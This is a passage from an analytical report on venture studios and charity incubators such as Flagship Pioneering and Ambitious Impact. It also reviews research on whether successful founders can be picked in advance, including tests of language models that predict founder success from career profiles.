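Kaleido argued that the compound was a food and that the studies tested only whether it was safe. The FDA disagreed, partly because the studies had measured things like fever and recovery. It sent Kaleido a warning letter in September 2021. Kaleido was losing about $23 million a quarter and had $56 million left. It cut 30% of its staff in January 2022, failed to restructure, and closed that April.

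Kaleido's managers made a bad decision about regulation, which no laboratory experiment could have predicted. So even a studio that tests its ideas well still depends on the judgment of the people it hires to run its companies.

Ma and Hu report that Flagship took Kaleido off its list of companies after Kaleido closed, so anyone who judged the firm by that list would miss this failure. Confino counted 45 current companies, 38 sales and stock market listings, and 20 closures since 2003. If these groups don't overlap, about a fifth of the companies had closed. The true failure rate is probably higher, because a company can be sold for less than its investors put in.

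### Founders on a salary

Flagship wants founding a company to be a profession that people can learn. Afeyan compares it to brain surgery, in which a few people are phenomenal but many others become competent with training. He said in 2019 that he hires junior staff straight from graduate school for the teams that originate companies, because experienced people have learned habits that would get in the way. New staff have to propose ideas that are almost certainly wrong and listen to experts explain what is wrong with them, which is hard for people who have always been rewarded for right answers.

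A scientist who leads one of these projects runs a small company, but Flagship provides the money, the laboratory and the finance manager. She will probably learn to test an idea and lead a team of 20, but she gets much less practice at persuading a skeptical investor. She also doesn't own the idea. The World Economic Forum's *Flagship Pioneering* says the firm holds all the patent rights to its innovations. According to Ma and Hu, the partner who led the company stays on the board as chief innovation officer when the outside chief executive arrives.

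Handing over a company after three years may be the best part of the job for a scientist who enjoys the early work and doesn't want to manage 300 people, though some people would hate it. Lovisa Afzelius, a computational scientist who joined from Pfizer in 2020, has helped to create and expand four companies, and Flagship Pioneering has since made her a general partner. She had 20 years of leadership experience, so the firm evidently doesn't always hire new graduates.

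A Flagship partner might lead the early years of four companies in a decade, with similar money and support each time, while an ARPA-E director usually creates one program. This repetition is useful for working out who makes a good research founder. Flagship could compare its partners' records with what it thought of them when it hired them. If it has done this, it doesn't seem to have published the results.

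Deep Science Ventures, a London firm, takes an approach between those of Flagship and Entrepreneurs First. Like Flagship, it starts with a problem that it thinks a new company could solve. But it recruits a scientist before deciding what the company will make, and that scientist helps develop the idea and then leads the company. Our materials scientist could join to work on lithium supply and end up with a company that has nothing to do with membranes. She would have a stronger claim to the idea than a Flagship employee, and would probably care about it more. However, the firm has to find people who can both develop an idea and lead a company, while Flagship can use different people for each.

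### Who owns the companies

Flagship calls itself the principal founder, funder and owner of its companies. It is their only investor for the first few years, so it starts with a much larger share than the 8% that Entrepreneurs First takes. Its share falls as others invest. Moderna had raised more than $1.9 billion by the time it went public in 2018, and PitchBook's *The story behind moderna’s IPO* shows that Flagship still owned 19.5% just before the offering. Afterwards, Flagship held 17.9%, worth about $1.35 billion. How Flagship divides the early shares between itself and the scientists who start a company doesn't seem to be public.

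Flagship also keeps a lot of control over its companies. Confino found that nearly every one had a Flagship employee on its board, and that the chief executives of two of the most prominent, Generate Biomedicines and Tessera Therapeutics, were Flagship partners. He described the boundary between the firm and its companies as sometimes "nebulous".

Afeyan sees this as an advantage. He says that in ordinary venture capital the investor has 20 companies and the founder has one, so they want different things when a company is in trouble, whereas at Flagship the inventors, managers and investors win or lose together. Their financial interests do align, but the arrangement also means that for about three years everyone who decides whether to continue works for the same firm. Experts criticize the ideas, but they have no money at stake, so they have less reason to look for flaws that others have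 missed than an outside investor who puts in $5 million.

Critics also doubt that Flagship's ideas are as original as it claims. Several academics and executives told Confino that Tessera, which edits genes to treat disease, was using prime editing, a method scientists at the Broad Institute had published in 2019. Geoffrey von Maltzahn, Tessera's founding chief executive, replied that Flagship had applied for a patent on a broader technology in August 2018, and that Tessera used different components, which he wouldn't describe. He said the dispute was largely about terminology.

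Flagship's leaders say that its ambitious research and its disdain for the usual way of starting companies make it an easy target for envy, and many of the critics do work for competitors. But Kiran Musunuru, who made the accusation by name, is a university geneticist. Tessera had published no peer-reviewed evidence of its main claim at the time, so outsiders couldn't settle the question. A company has good reasons to keep its methods secret, but a research organization that others are supposed to learn from would need to be much more open.

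### How Flagship has fared in 2025 and 2026

Flagship last announced a large fundraising in July 2024, when it raised $3.6 billion to create about 25 more companies, according to Endpoints News' *Flagship reels in $3.6B to create 25 new companies*. That is about $144 million per company, nearly six times what Afeyan said a new company spends before it separates, so Flagship presumably expects to keep supporting many of them afterwards. It managed $14 billion in total. In August 2026, it announced that it had created a new post to lead its fundraising (Flagship Pioneering, 2026).

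Flagship's older companies have had a harder time. The drug company Regeneron invested $150 million in Tessera in December 2025, but the following month Tessera gave notice that it would lay off 90 people, according to Fierce Biotech's *Flagship-founded Tessera plans to lay off 90 employees in March*. Nearly eight years after Flagship founded it, Tessera was still preparing for its first human trial.

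Moderna shed nearly 1,400 jobs as demand for COVID-19 vaccines fell, according to Banker & Tradesman's *Life Sciences Jobs Fall in Mass. for First Time in 20 Years*. Moderna also announced successful trial results for a personalized melanoma vaccine made with Merck. Those results seem to weaken a criticism from François Vigneault, a competitor, who told Confino in 2023 that everything Moderna was set up to do besides COVID-19 vaccines had failed.

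Flagship's holdings of listed American shares fell from $1.52 billion in March 2024 to $236 million a year later, according to PortfolioSavvy's copies of its regulatory filings, *Flagship Pioneering Inc. (Noubar B. Afeyan)* (2024) and *Flagship Pioneering, LLC* (2025). Flagship didn't necessarily lose that much, because it may have sold shares. The filings are also under slightly different company names, so they may not cover the same holdings.

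Flagship is still starting companies. BioWorld reported that Expedition Medicines, which designs drugs that bind permanently to their targets, launched in October 2025 with $50 million from Flagship after three years of development. Serif also received $50 million, twice the figure Afeyan cited for a new company in 2019.

Many of Flagship's newer ventures depend on AI. Lila Sciences, which Flagship now lists among its companies, is building AI systems to design and run scientific experiments. Generate uses AI to design proteins and has completed an early trial of an asthma drug, according to Reuters' *Venture firm Flagship bets £100 million to build AI-driven drug companies in Britain*. Early trials mainly test whether a drug seems safe, so it is too soon to say whether AI has produced a better drug.

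In November 2026, Flagship Pioneering (2026) announced a £100 million laboratory in London to create companies that use AI throughout their work. It expects to recruit and train about 50 scientists and managers there. Entrepreneurs First found that its program did much worse in most other cities than in London, and Flagship will find out whether its methods work outside Boston. A good first test would be to compare the survival rates of London and Boston prototypes after five years.

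### Whether studios do better than ordinary venture funds

There seems to be no independent study showing that venture studios outperform ordinary venture investing. Trade groups for studios advertise much higher returns, but their figures deserve little weight because the groups exist to promote studios, and studios that have closed or done badly are unlikely to report their results. Such comparisons can also leave out the money a studio spent on ideas it abandoned, and at Flagship that spending is a normal part of making a company.

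The returns on Flagship's own funds are more informative. Ma and Hu took these from Preqin, a company that collects data on private investments, in August 2022:

| Fund | Year | Size | Annual return after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2000 | $156 million | 5.0% |
| II | 2004 | $152 million | 0.3% |
| III | 2007 | $235 million | −16.6% |
| IV | 2010 | $269 million | 51.8% |
| V | 2015 | $585 million | 39.1% |
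| Special Opportunities I | 2016 | $285 million | 3.2% |
| VI | 2017 | $618 million | 68.1% |
| Special Opportunities II | 2019 | $824 million | 20.2% |

Three of the eight funds did extremely well. Fund IV started the same year as Moderna, so much of its return probably came from Moderna. Funds V and VI ranked in the top quarter of funds from the same period, which suggests that Flagship's success goes beyond Moderna. But both were still young, and much of their return was probably on paper. Codiak went bankrupt the following March.

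The poor returns of the early funds are weak evidence against the studio approach, because in those years Flagship also backed outside companies, including one that made marketing software. Even in the data up to 2022, about a third of its investments were in companies it hadn't created. Flagship could provide a better comparison than the trade groups' figures by publishing separate returns for the companies it created and those it only invested in, broken down by year and industry. The same people would have chosen both groups, so a large difference would be fairly good evidence about whether creating the companies helps.

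## Ambitious Impact: recruiting founders where there are no customers

Ambitious Impact (AIM), a charity based in London, also chooses an idea before it looks for a leader. But the people its organizations help don't pay, so there is no market test. A charity that gives new parents bad advice can carry on for years, because the parents don't pay for it and the donors who do may live on another continent. AIM therefore needs evidence other than sales to judge which of its charities are worth keeping.

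Ambitious Impact was called Charity Entrepreneurship until 2024, and that is still its legal name and the name of its main program. Since 2018 the program has helped start more than 50 charities that work on problems from lead poisoning to the welfare of farmed fish, according to Coefficient Giving's *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026). It has traditionally recruited through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money.

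### From 240 ideas to a seed grant

Staff begin with a long list of possible charities. In a research round on incomes and economic growth that ended in early 2025, they started with about 240 ideas and recommended four, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's trustees' report (2025). They want methods with good evidence behind them that would do a lot of good per dollar.

Applicants to Charity Entrepreneurship's program don't need an idea of their own. They fill in a form with personality questions and two short answers, then have interviews and take two tests of about three hours each. In one test, they compare career options, and in the other, they do tasks meant to reveal the traits a founder needs. Charity Entrepreneurship promises applicants that the process will take them no more than ten hours. It almost never admits anyone whose tests are weak, and it complains that many submitted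 tests look like 30 minutes' work.

Samantha Kagel, the chief executive since December 2025, told Coefficient Giving that personality matters much more than credentials. She looks for grit and a "dogged focus on impact". A written test probably measures how well the administrator reasons about evidence, but it can't measure how she treats a partner when they disagree.

The program lets staff see that. Over eight weeks, each participant does small projects with several others and tries out several of the recommended ideas. She also learns to estimate cost-effectiveness and plan a first year's work. Kagel says staff now try to bring out conflict between partners early, because charities often fail when their co-founders fall out. Near the end, staff set a large goal and let participants work towards it on their own for two weeks.

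If she finds a partner, the two of them will run the charity from the start, whereas Flagship usually brings in an experienced manager. They can also change the plan, and about a quarter of the charities depart from the incubator's original guidance. A few ideas, such as a campaign to reduce salt intake, need founders with a particular background, and Charity Entrepreneurship recruits for those separately. A program that starts research organizations would probably need specialists much more often.

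Finally, the pair write a proposal. Staff comment on it and send it to the Seed Network, a group of about 30 individual donors. About 85% of participants get first-year funding. In December 2025 four new charities shared $696,000, or $174,000 each, according to Ambitious Impact's *Announcing four new charities!* (2025). The donors therefore turn down few teams, unlike the investment committee at Entrepreneurs First, which seems to turn down most of them. Ambitious Impact does nearly all its filtering earlier, when staff choose the ideas and the people.

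### How many charities start, and how many close

The latest full grading of the charities seems to be from March 2023, when there were 23. In *After launch. How are CE charities progressing?*, written for the incubator, Zarosa (2023) sorted them into the three groups at the bottom of this table.

| Measure | Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | "Thousands", for 10 to 20 places in each program | Year to March 2025 | Charity Entrepreneurship |
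| Charities started in a year by the main program | 9 | Year to March 2025 | Charity Entrepreneurship |
| Charities started in total | Over 50 | July 2026 | Coefficient Giving |
| Closed within two years | About 25% | July 2026 | Coefficient Giving |
| As cost-effective as the strongest charities in their field, or more so | 40% | March 2023 | Zarosa |
| Having some impact, but less or less certain | 40% | March 2023 | Zarosa |
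| Closed, or might close | 20% | March 2023 | Zarosa |

The trustees don't say exactly how many people applied to the charity program. *AIM's Founding to Give Program* (Baas and T.K., 2026) reports that a sister program, for companies that promise money to charity, received over 3,000 applications in two rounds and accepted 38 founders, or just over 1%. Those founders started 24 companies, but Ambitious Impact has decided not to run a third round for now.

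Coefficient Giving's interviewer describes the 50-odd charities as "still active", which seems inconsistent with a quarter of them closing. The trustees said in 2025 that nine charities were almost 20% of all those launched, so the total then was a little over 45. The 50-odd therefore probably include every charity the program has ever started, and about a dozen of them have presumably closed.

About nine of the 23 charities (40 percent) were graded at the top level in 2023. Almost two years later, Ambitious Impact's *Celebrating AIM's Externally Recommended Incubated Charities* (2024) listed outside reviews and large donations for only six, though it left out some reviews that weren't public. Ambitious Impact also said that the vast majority of its charities, by then more than 40, had only internal assessments, so some of the top grades in 2023 were probably based on its own estimates.

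### Ansh, which won a grant from GiveWell

Ansh started in April 2023 with a seed grant of $130,000. It pays for nurses in hospitals in Rajasthan, India, who help parents give very small newborns *kangaroo care*, which means holding them against the skin, breastfeeding them and watching for signs of danger. Ansh initially expected to save a life for less than $2,500 in its first year and less than $900 once it had grown, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's *ANSH*.

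GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, recommended a grant of almost $2 million to Ansh in December 2024. In *Ansh — Kangaroo Care Scaling Grant, Rajasthan, India (December 2024)*, GiveWell estimated that the grant would reach 23,181 babies at about $85 each. It guessed that 12% of them would die without the program. Ansh's own records showed a death rate of about 6%, which is 47% lower before rounding. Because GiveWell wasn't sure of the 12%, it cut the 47% to 28%. Multiplying 23,181 by the unrounded versions of 12% and 28% gives 789 deaths averted, at about $2,500 per death.

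If GiveWell had accepted the 47%, it would have estimated that the grant would avert about 1,300 deaths at $1,500 each. If the true death rate without the program is 9% and Ansh's figure of about 6% is right, the grant would avert roughly 600 to 700 deaths at around $3,000 each. Nobody had measured deaths among small babies in these hospitals before Ansh arrived, and GiveWell didn't expect the grant to fix that.

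The decision therefore rested mainly on strong evidence from earlier studies that kangaroo care saves lives. Ansh's records added some support, and a consultant spent three days visiting its hospitals. GiveWell worried that Ansh had few senior staff besides its chief executive, but thought a young organization could solve this with more money. It also wrote down predictions, such as a 55% chance that Ansh would be working in 15 facilities by the end of 2025. This is a good habit for any funder that funds new leaders, because anyone can check the predictions later.

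GiveWell's estimate agrees with Ansh's forecast for its first year but is nearly three times the forecast for a larger program. Ansh may still get cheaper as it grows. By July 2026 it was treating over 1,600 babies a month, so it has at least shown that it can expand.

### Maternal Health Initiative, which closed itself

Maternal Health Initiative received $220,000 in 2022 to improve contraception advice for women who had recently given birth. According to Charity Entrepreneurship's *MATERNAL HEALTH INITIATIVE*, early estimates suggested the charity could compete with GiveWell's top charities. Its two founders chose to work in northern Ghana, and in late 2023 they tested two versions of the program at six hospitals. One gave the advice at check-ups in the first weeks after birth, and the other at later child health clinics.

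The team hoped to raise contraceptive use by about 10 percentage points. Use went from 2% to 5% among women at the check-ups, which could easily have been chance, and from 15% to 14% at the clinics. When the team phoned women from the check-ups two weeks later, 22% were using contraception, but the team reached only 41 women and didn't fully trust the result. So the clinic version seemed to have failed, and it was unclear whether the check-up version worked.

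The founders closed the charity because they came to doubt the idea itself. Almost all the women at the check-ups were breastfeeding, which makes pregnancy less likely, and 98% of those surveyed at the end weren't having sex, so giving them contraceptives would prevent few pregnancies. They found only three studies of similar programs that had counted pregnancies. Two showed no effect and the third a very small one. The founders concluded that even a rise of 10 points wouldn't be worth the money, and they passed the charity's funds to other organizations.

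The incubator had recommended the idea in 2020, according to Asterisk's *Why We Shut Down*, before the three studies came out. But its researchers could have spent a few days looking into how many of these women were likely to become pregnant, which might have saved the founders more than a year. Kagel considers the closure a failure of the idea rather than of the team, and says she is fairly happy with it because everyone learned something.

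The founders deserve a lot of credit for stopping, since no customer or donor forced them to. The decision was probably easier because they, like Flagship's scientists, could expect to find other work. One of them, Ben Williamson, seems to have joined the incubator's senior staff in April 2024.

### Comparing charities without prices

Donors can compare health charities by the cost of averting a death or a *disability-adjusted life year* (DALY), which is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. The incubator estimates that its road safety charity will avert a DALY for $8 and its lead research charity for $20. In one respect this is better than a market, because it counts benefits to people who can't pay for them, such as babies whose parents have no money.

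The charities with the best cost-effectiveness estimates are often the hardest to test. A new institute that will press Indian states to spend their welfare budgets better is estimated to cost under $4 per DALY, while Ansh's first forecast was $58. The institute may be that good, because changing a large budget can help a lot of people. But its estimate depends on a guess about whether officials will listen, which a donor can't check by counting patients.

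Animal charities use a different unit, the suffering-adjusted day, so a donor choosing between helping fish and helping newborn babies has to make a moral judgment that no field trial can settle.

GiveWell often compares charities with giving cash to poor people, and it rated Ansh 13 times as good as cash. It has since concluded that cash does three to four times as much good as it used to think, but it keeps the old benchmark so that its figures stay comparable. Against the new estimate, Ansh would be only three or four times as good as cash. Using the old benchmark doesn't change how charities rank against each other, but it makes them look better relative to cash than GiveWell now thinks they are.

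Field trials can correct an estimate, though they cost far more than a seed grant. Family Empowerment Media, another of the incubator's charities, broadcasts radio messages about family planning in Nigeria. Zarosa wrote that contraceptive use in one region rose by 75% during a period that overlapped with the charity's campaign. Ambitious Impact later gave the same 75% figure for women who had listened. The first claim is about a whole region and the second only about listeners, and neither shows what would have happened without the broadcasts. In 2023 GiveWell recommended $500,000 for a randomized trial, which should give a much better estimate of their effect.

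### How independent the judges are

The incubator's largest donor is Good Ventures, the foundation behind Coefficient Giving. It gave £1.95 million of the £4.33 million that Ambitious Impact received in the year to March 2025, or 45%. Founders Pledge, which also evaluates charities, gave £287,000. Both are among the four organizations that Ambitious Impact tells donors have recognized its charities. A funder has good reason to want honest results, but it also looks better if the incubator it chose does well.

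GiveWell is more independent, as it doesn't appear among the incubator's main donors. It had funded nine of the charities by early 2025, which is the best outside evidence that the program works. But some of these grants are stronger evidence than others. GiveWell recommended $8.2 million for Fortify Health, which adds nutrients to flour in India, while its $247,118 grant to Spiro, a tuberculosis charity, was small and exploratory. GiveWell hadn't evaluated Family Empowerment Media in depth when it paid for the trial.

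The Seed Network is much closer to the incubator. Its members have often been excited about the program's past results, and the incubator's staff help improve the proposals that members read. The charities later measure their own results and report them to the incubator each year. Former participants also sit on the incubator's board. The trustees argue that alumni understand the work and can hold managers to account, which is reasonable, but people who owe their careers to a program may find it hard to say that it isn't working.

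Ambitious Impact has considered setting up a separate team to decide which of its charities get further grants, so that coaches don't have to judge the founders they advise. This would reduce the influence of personal loyalty on those decisions, but they still wouldn't be independent of Ambitious Impact. There also seems to be no published outside evaluation of the incubator as a whole.

### What critics said in 2023

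Readers raised several objections to Zarosa's grading. One reader, posting as Grayden, asked whether the measurement was "tautological", since the incubator picks ideas that it estimates to be good and then uses similar estimates to declare them successful. Joey Savoie, then its chief executive, agreed that this was a real concern and said outside evaluators were the answer. Grayden replied that outsiders may rely on the same flawed research. The Maternal Health Initiative turned out to be a good example of this problem, because much of the research in its field measured how many women took up contraception rather than how many became pregnant.

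Another reader, lilly, found the success rates "implausibly good" for such young charities, and noted that the post was also an advertisement for the program. Savoie had already argued that charities face less competition than companies, and that a charity spending $1 million a year can count as a success when a start-up investor would barely notice it. These differences explain why the rate could be higher than for start-ups, but they aren't evidence that 40% of the charities had reached the top level.

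Nick Laing objected to counting people "reached", because he could reach a million people in Uganda with any message for $10,000. Zarosa agreed in general, but said the impact of young charities was hard to measure. The incubator still tells donors that its charities have reached 75 million people.

Ambitious Impact seems to have become more tolerant of failure. In 2023 Savoie worried that riskier charities might take money from stronger ones. Kagel now says that the 25% closure rate could be higher, and that the real failures are charities that have "middling impact for too long".

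### Whether the tests predict good founders

Ambitious Impact has said that its selection scores have a correlation of about 0.7 with how charities are doing two years later. That would be remarkably high, since 1 is a perfect correlation, but Ambitious Impact doesn't seem to have published the data. If the figure is based on 20 charities, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. It may also be inflated if staff judged the charities, because they may look more kindly on a founder's results if they remember that she did very well on the selection test.

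In an early round, Charity Entrepreneurship accepted 17 of 145 applicants, and 13 took part. According to the published figures, interview scores had a correlation of 0.59 with acceptance, and test scores 0.47. But staff used these scores to decide whom to accept, so the correlations mostly show how much weight they gave each one. The correlation between interview and test scores was only about 0.2, so they probably measured different things, which is a good reason to use both.

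The trustees now say the main limit on starting more charities is finding enough outstanding founders. They want at least one exceptional charity from each group, but admit that "we do not yet fully understand the causal mechanisms driving outsized success". A test could predict which founders will do reasonably well and still miss the few who will do extraordinarily well.

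## Can successful founders and research leaders be picked in advance?

Entrepreneurs First looks for outliers, Ambitious Impact trusts its tests, and Activate says it puts an applicant's strengths ahead of the project. All three believe they can recognize good founders before those people have founded anything. Researchers have tested beliefs like this by comparing early assessments of people and projects by judges, investors or computer models with what happened years later. Most of these studies follow businesses, because sales and investment are easy to count. A few follow scientists, and hardly any follow people who lead research organizations.

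### Most picks fail even when the program chooses well

Suppose 2 in every 100 applicants would build an outstanding organization. A program that picks 100 applicants at random should expect 2 successes. A program that picks three times better than chance should expect 6 successes and 94 failures. Anyone who met those 94 people might well conclude that the program can't recognize talent.

Even the best investors seem to pick highly successful founders only rarely. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) counts founders as successful if their company raised more than $500 million, or was acquired or went public at a valuation above that. It puts the success rate at 1.9% for American start-ups in general, 3.2% for those backed by the accelerator Y Combinator, and 5.6% for those that leading venture firms back at the very beginning. The 5.6% probably overstates how well these firms choose,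 because some of their advantage may also come from their help and reputation.

A program also makes mistakes that nobody sees. If 10,000 people apply, 200 of them would succeed. A program with 100 places that picks 6 of those 200 turns away the other 194.

Claims about prediction depend heavily on what counts as success. *DIALECTIC* (2026) lists earlier attempts to predict start-up success. One counted any company that survived for five years, and another counted companies that raised a sizable investment within a year. High accuracy can also mean very little when successes are rare. If 2% of founders succeed, a model that predicts failure for everybody is right 98% of the time but finds no successes. One study on the list was right about 82% of companies but identified only 3% of those that were later acquired.

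### Judges at a Nigerian business plan competition

YouWiN!, a competition in Nigeria, attracted almost 24,000 applicants in 2011. The organizers offered the best 6,000 a four-day course, received 4,517 business plans, and gave 1,200 winners grants averaging almost $50,000. McKenzie and Sansone, in *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, studied about 2,500 of the people who submitted plans and had results for 85% of them three years later.

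Twenty judges who knew Nigerian business spent 30 to 45 minutes on each plan and scored it out of 100, without knowing whose it was. Among people who didn't win, those with higher scores were no more likely to be in business three years later, and their firms had no more staff, sales or profit. Among the winners, higher scorers employed slightly more people, but they had also received larger grants, and the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for grant size.

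One part of the score, the judges' rating of each applicant's ability to manage, was a better predictor. Among non-winners, a higher rating went with better results on all four measures, mostly because higher-rated applicants were more likely to be running a business at all. This is mildly encouraging for programs that back people, but the rating didn't predict results among the winners, who are the people a funder would be supporting.

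McKenzie and Sansone also tried simple models that used a few facts about each applicant, and machine learning models that could use 566 facts. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether a non-winner would be in business three years later.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Making the same prediction for everyone | 59% |
| Judges' scores | No better |
| A 12-question puzzle test of abstract reasoning | 67% |
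| Two simple models chosen by economists | 64% and 67% |
| Three machine-learning methods | 60% to 66% |

A short puzzle test therefore predicted success as well as anything else did, and much better than judges who had read plans averaging 13,000 words. Being male or older was also correlated with success among the non-winners, but a program could hardly select on those traits fairly, and the correlation may partly reflect obstacles that women and younger people face.

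Funders who want a few outstanding ventures will care more about how well a method identifies the top firms. Picking at random would find 10% of the firms that ended up in the top tenth for employment or profit. Picking by the judges' scores found 13% to 16%, and most of the other methods found around 20%. These figures are uncertain because each test had only about 21 top firms to find.

Neither people's scores on a standard grit questionnaire nor their attitude to risk predicted anything. Grit, which Ambitious Impact's chief executive says she looks for, may still matter. Everyone in the study had applied, completed a course and written a very long plan, so the people with the least grit had probably dropped out already.

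### Why a good test can stop working after the first cut

Statisticians call this problem *restriction of range*. Once a program has screened out people who score badly on something, the remaining scores may be too similar to predict who will do better. This seems to have happened with education in Nigeria. Only 5.5% of young Nigerians have a university education, but 64% of the people invited to the course had one. Among those who then submitted plans, McKenzie and Sansone found no sign that better-educated people did better.

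Suppose 1,000 people take a test, and their scores have a correlation of 0.5 with how well they would run an organization. That is a good test, accounting for a quarter of the variation in results. The program admits the 100 people with the highest scores. If scores and results follow the usual bell curve, the correlation among those 100 is only about 0.23, and the test accounts for about 5% of the variation. An evaluator who followed all 100 would have less than a two-in-three chance of detecting any link between scores and results. She might conclude that the test was worthless, even though it had worked well for choosing those 100 from the original 1,000.

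The same arithmetic makes Ambitious Impact's claimed correlation of 0.7 harder to believe, because it comes from founders who had already passed the selection. If they were the top tenth of applicants on the score used for that correlation, the correlation among all applicants would have to be about 0.92, and hardly any test of people comes close to that. But Ambitious Impact doesn't choose on one score alone, so its selection probably narrowed the range of scores less than this assumes.

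Restriction of range doesn't fully explain the Nigerian judges' poor predictions. They gave the non-winners scores from 2 to 73 points, and even the applicants whose plans they thought were terrible did no worse than the rest.

### Judging an idea without meeting the founder

Expert judgment seems to work better for some technologies than for others. MIT's Venture Mentoring Service gives free advice to people connected with the university who want to start a company. When someone joins, the staff send a short summary of the idea to all active mentors, more than 100 on average, and each mentor says whether they want to help. The summary contains very little about the founder.

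In *Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?*, Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2015) measured the promise of 652 ventures that joined between 2005 and 2012 by how many mentors were interested in each. The founders never learned this number, and most of the interested mentors didn't become heavily involved. A high rating therefore couldn't easily cause the success it predicted, as an investor's approval can by bringing in money.

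About 22% of the ventures eventually had regular sales. For ventures that drew one standard deviation more interest from mentors, the chance was 3.8 percentage points higher, or about 26%. So the mentors could tell better ideas from worse ones, but most of the ideas they liked never led to regular sales.

The mentors showed nearly all of this ability with ventures in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, especially those that grew out of academic research or had applied for patents. There was no evidence that they could tell which ideas for consumer websites and business software would succeed. A later version of the study, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, covers 537 ventures and 251 experts and finds the same difference.

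This suggests that even a short summary contains useful information for choosing among technical projects, and that a program shouldn't ignore a founder's idea just because it may change. But Scott and colleagues measured sales, so they would have counted our materials scientist's free survey of membranes as a failure, however many laboratories used it.

Interest from mentors with little or no experience in a venture's industry predicted its success, as did interest from mentors without doctorates. Mentors with industry experience did not drive the result. Scott and colleagues don't think expertise is a handicap. Few mentors were specialists in any given field, so a venture's specialist rating depended on a handful of people, while the general rating averaged many opinions. A program might therefore learn more by asking 30 sensible people to read one page than by asking three experts to read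 50 pages, though nobody seems to have tested this for research organizations.

### What investors learn from rating a team

*Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) examined more than 8,000 start-ups that a Chicago investor considered between 2015 and 2021. The investor analyzed 366 of them closely and backed 114. The table shows how much venture capital the start-ups in the investor's home region, the American Midwest, had raised by March 2024.

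| Investor's decision | At least $1 million | At least $10 million | At least $25 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected without close analysis | 24% | 7% | 3% |
| Analyzed, then rejected | 61% | 15% | 5% |
| Backed | 88% | 32% | 13% |

The investor clearly did better than chance, and both its quick first look and its close analysis were useful. The start-ups it rejected after analysis did much better than those it dismissed at once, although it funded neither group. However, other investors may have shared its tastes, in which case the table partly measures agreement among venture capitalists.

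The investor also scored each start-up it analyzed on its team, market, product and prospects for a later sale or investment. The team score included the founders' skills, experience and passion for the business. Start-ups with strong teams were more likely to raise $1 million, but the team score did not predict which start-ups would raise $10 million or survive. The product score did predict which would raise larger sums. Jang and Kaplan conclude that venture capitalists probably give too much weight to the team when they first invest.

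This is a problem for talent investors, who commit before there is a product to score, but it isn't decisive. The investor analyzed only about 4% of the start-ups it saw and had rejected most of the others before scoring any teams, so the scored teams may have varied too little to show how much team quality matters (restriction of range). Start-ups that scored well on both team and product were also more likely to raise $10 million or $25 million, so good people may matter most when they have something good to build. The team score mostly recorded an outsider's impression of the founders, whereas a matching program can watch them for weeks.

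### Past success and age

Someone who has already built a successful company is an obvious person to back. *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2009) compared founders with and without a record of success. Its sample was several thousand venture-backed companies from 1986 to 2003, according to a summary by strategy+business, and it counted a company as successful if it went public or filed to do so. Founders who had succeeded before had a 30% chance of success, compared with 20% for those who had failed before and 18% for first-time founders, according to a later article by one of the researchers (Lerner, 2010, *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital*).

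Founders who have succeeded before are about 1.7 times as likely to succeed as first-time founders, but 70% of them still fail to do it again. Part of their advantage may come from things other than skill at running a company. Gompers and colleagues found that successful founders tended to choose the right industry at the right time, and suppliers and customers may be more willing to deal with someone who has succeeded before. The small gap between founders who had failed before (20%) and first-time founders (18%) also gives little support to the popular idea that founders learn a lot from failing.

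Most of the programs in earlier sections can't use past success, because they look for people who have never founded anything. They could pay more attention to age. In *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (2020), Azoulay, Jones, Kim and Miranda used US government records on 2.7 million founders of companies with at least one employee. Founders were about 42 on average when the company started, and 45 for the fastest-growing one in a thousand companies. A 50-year-old founder was about 1.8 times as likely as a 30-year-old to start one of those top companies, and experience in the same industry helped a lot.

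A program shouldn't respond by turning away 25-year-olds. The older founders' chance of success was nearly twice as high but still tiny, and those who did well may have had money and contacts that a program could provide to younger people. But the study weakens the case for recruiting mainly from people who have just left university. It also bears more directly on leadership than most research on scientists, because these founders had to hire people and grow an organization.

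### Language models that read a founder's career history

Chen and colleagues built a test for AI models from the profiles of 9,000 founders, most of whom started American companies between 2010 and 2018. Each profile lists the founder's education, jobs and earlier companies up to the founding, without names or dates. The researchers included 810 successful founders, or 9%. This is far above the real rate, but it makes models easier to compare.

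Chen and colleagues asked nine language models to pick out the founders who would succeed. GPT-4o had the best overall score. It found 16% of the successful founders, and 29% of its picks had succeeded. DeepSeek-V3 picked far fewer founders. It was right about 59% of them but found only 3% of the successful ones. The researchers conclude that several models outperform leading venture firms.

GPT-4o's advantage shrinks at the real success rate, which is 1.9% of founders. If it still found the same share of successful founders and wrongly picked the same share of the others, about 7% of its picks would succeed, slightly above the 5.6% for leading venture firms. The comparison also favors the model because it could pick any founder in the dataset, while a venture firm can back only founders who come to it and accept its money.

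Models may also recognize some of the founders. When the researchers asked a model with web search to identify 300 successful founders from their anonymous profiles, it named 15% correctly. A model without web search named about 1%. When the profiles were less heavily disguised, 46% of GPT-4o's picks succeeded instead of 29%, and Chen and colleagues suspect this was mainly because it recognized some of the founders. Testing an AI tool on famous past founders could therefore easily mislead a funder. Forecasting companies whose results nobody knows yet avoids the problem, and *YC Bench* (2026) sets up a live test like this with start-ups from Y Combinator.

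In *When Career Data Runs Out*, Ihlamur (2026) tried to predict success as well as possible from the same profiles, using 28 measures such as seniority, the size of past employers and how relevant a degree was to the new company. The resulting model picked 224 people from 4,500 profiles that the organizers had kept private, and 73 of them had succeeded, compared with about 20 expected from 224 random picks. But the model missed the other 332 successful founders.

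Much of what the model could predict came from whether a founder had already sold a company or taken one public. Founders who had done so succeeded 23% of the time, and those who had done it twice succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 8.5% for everyone else. A rule that picked anyone with such a record did almost as well as the full model in earlier tests. But about 84% of successful founders had no such record, and Ihlamur found nothing in their careers that reliably distinguished them from founders who failed. Adding a language model's reading of each profile didn't help.

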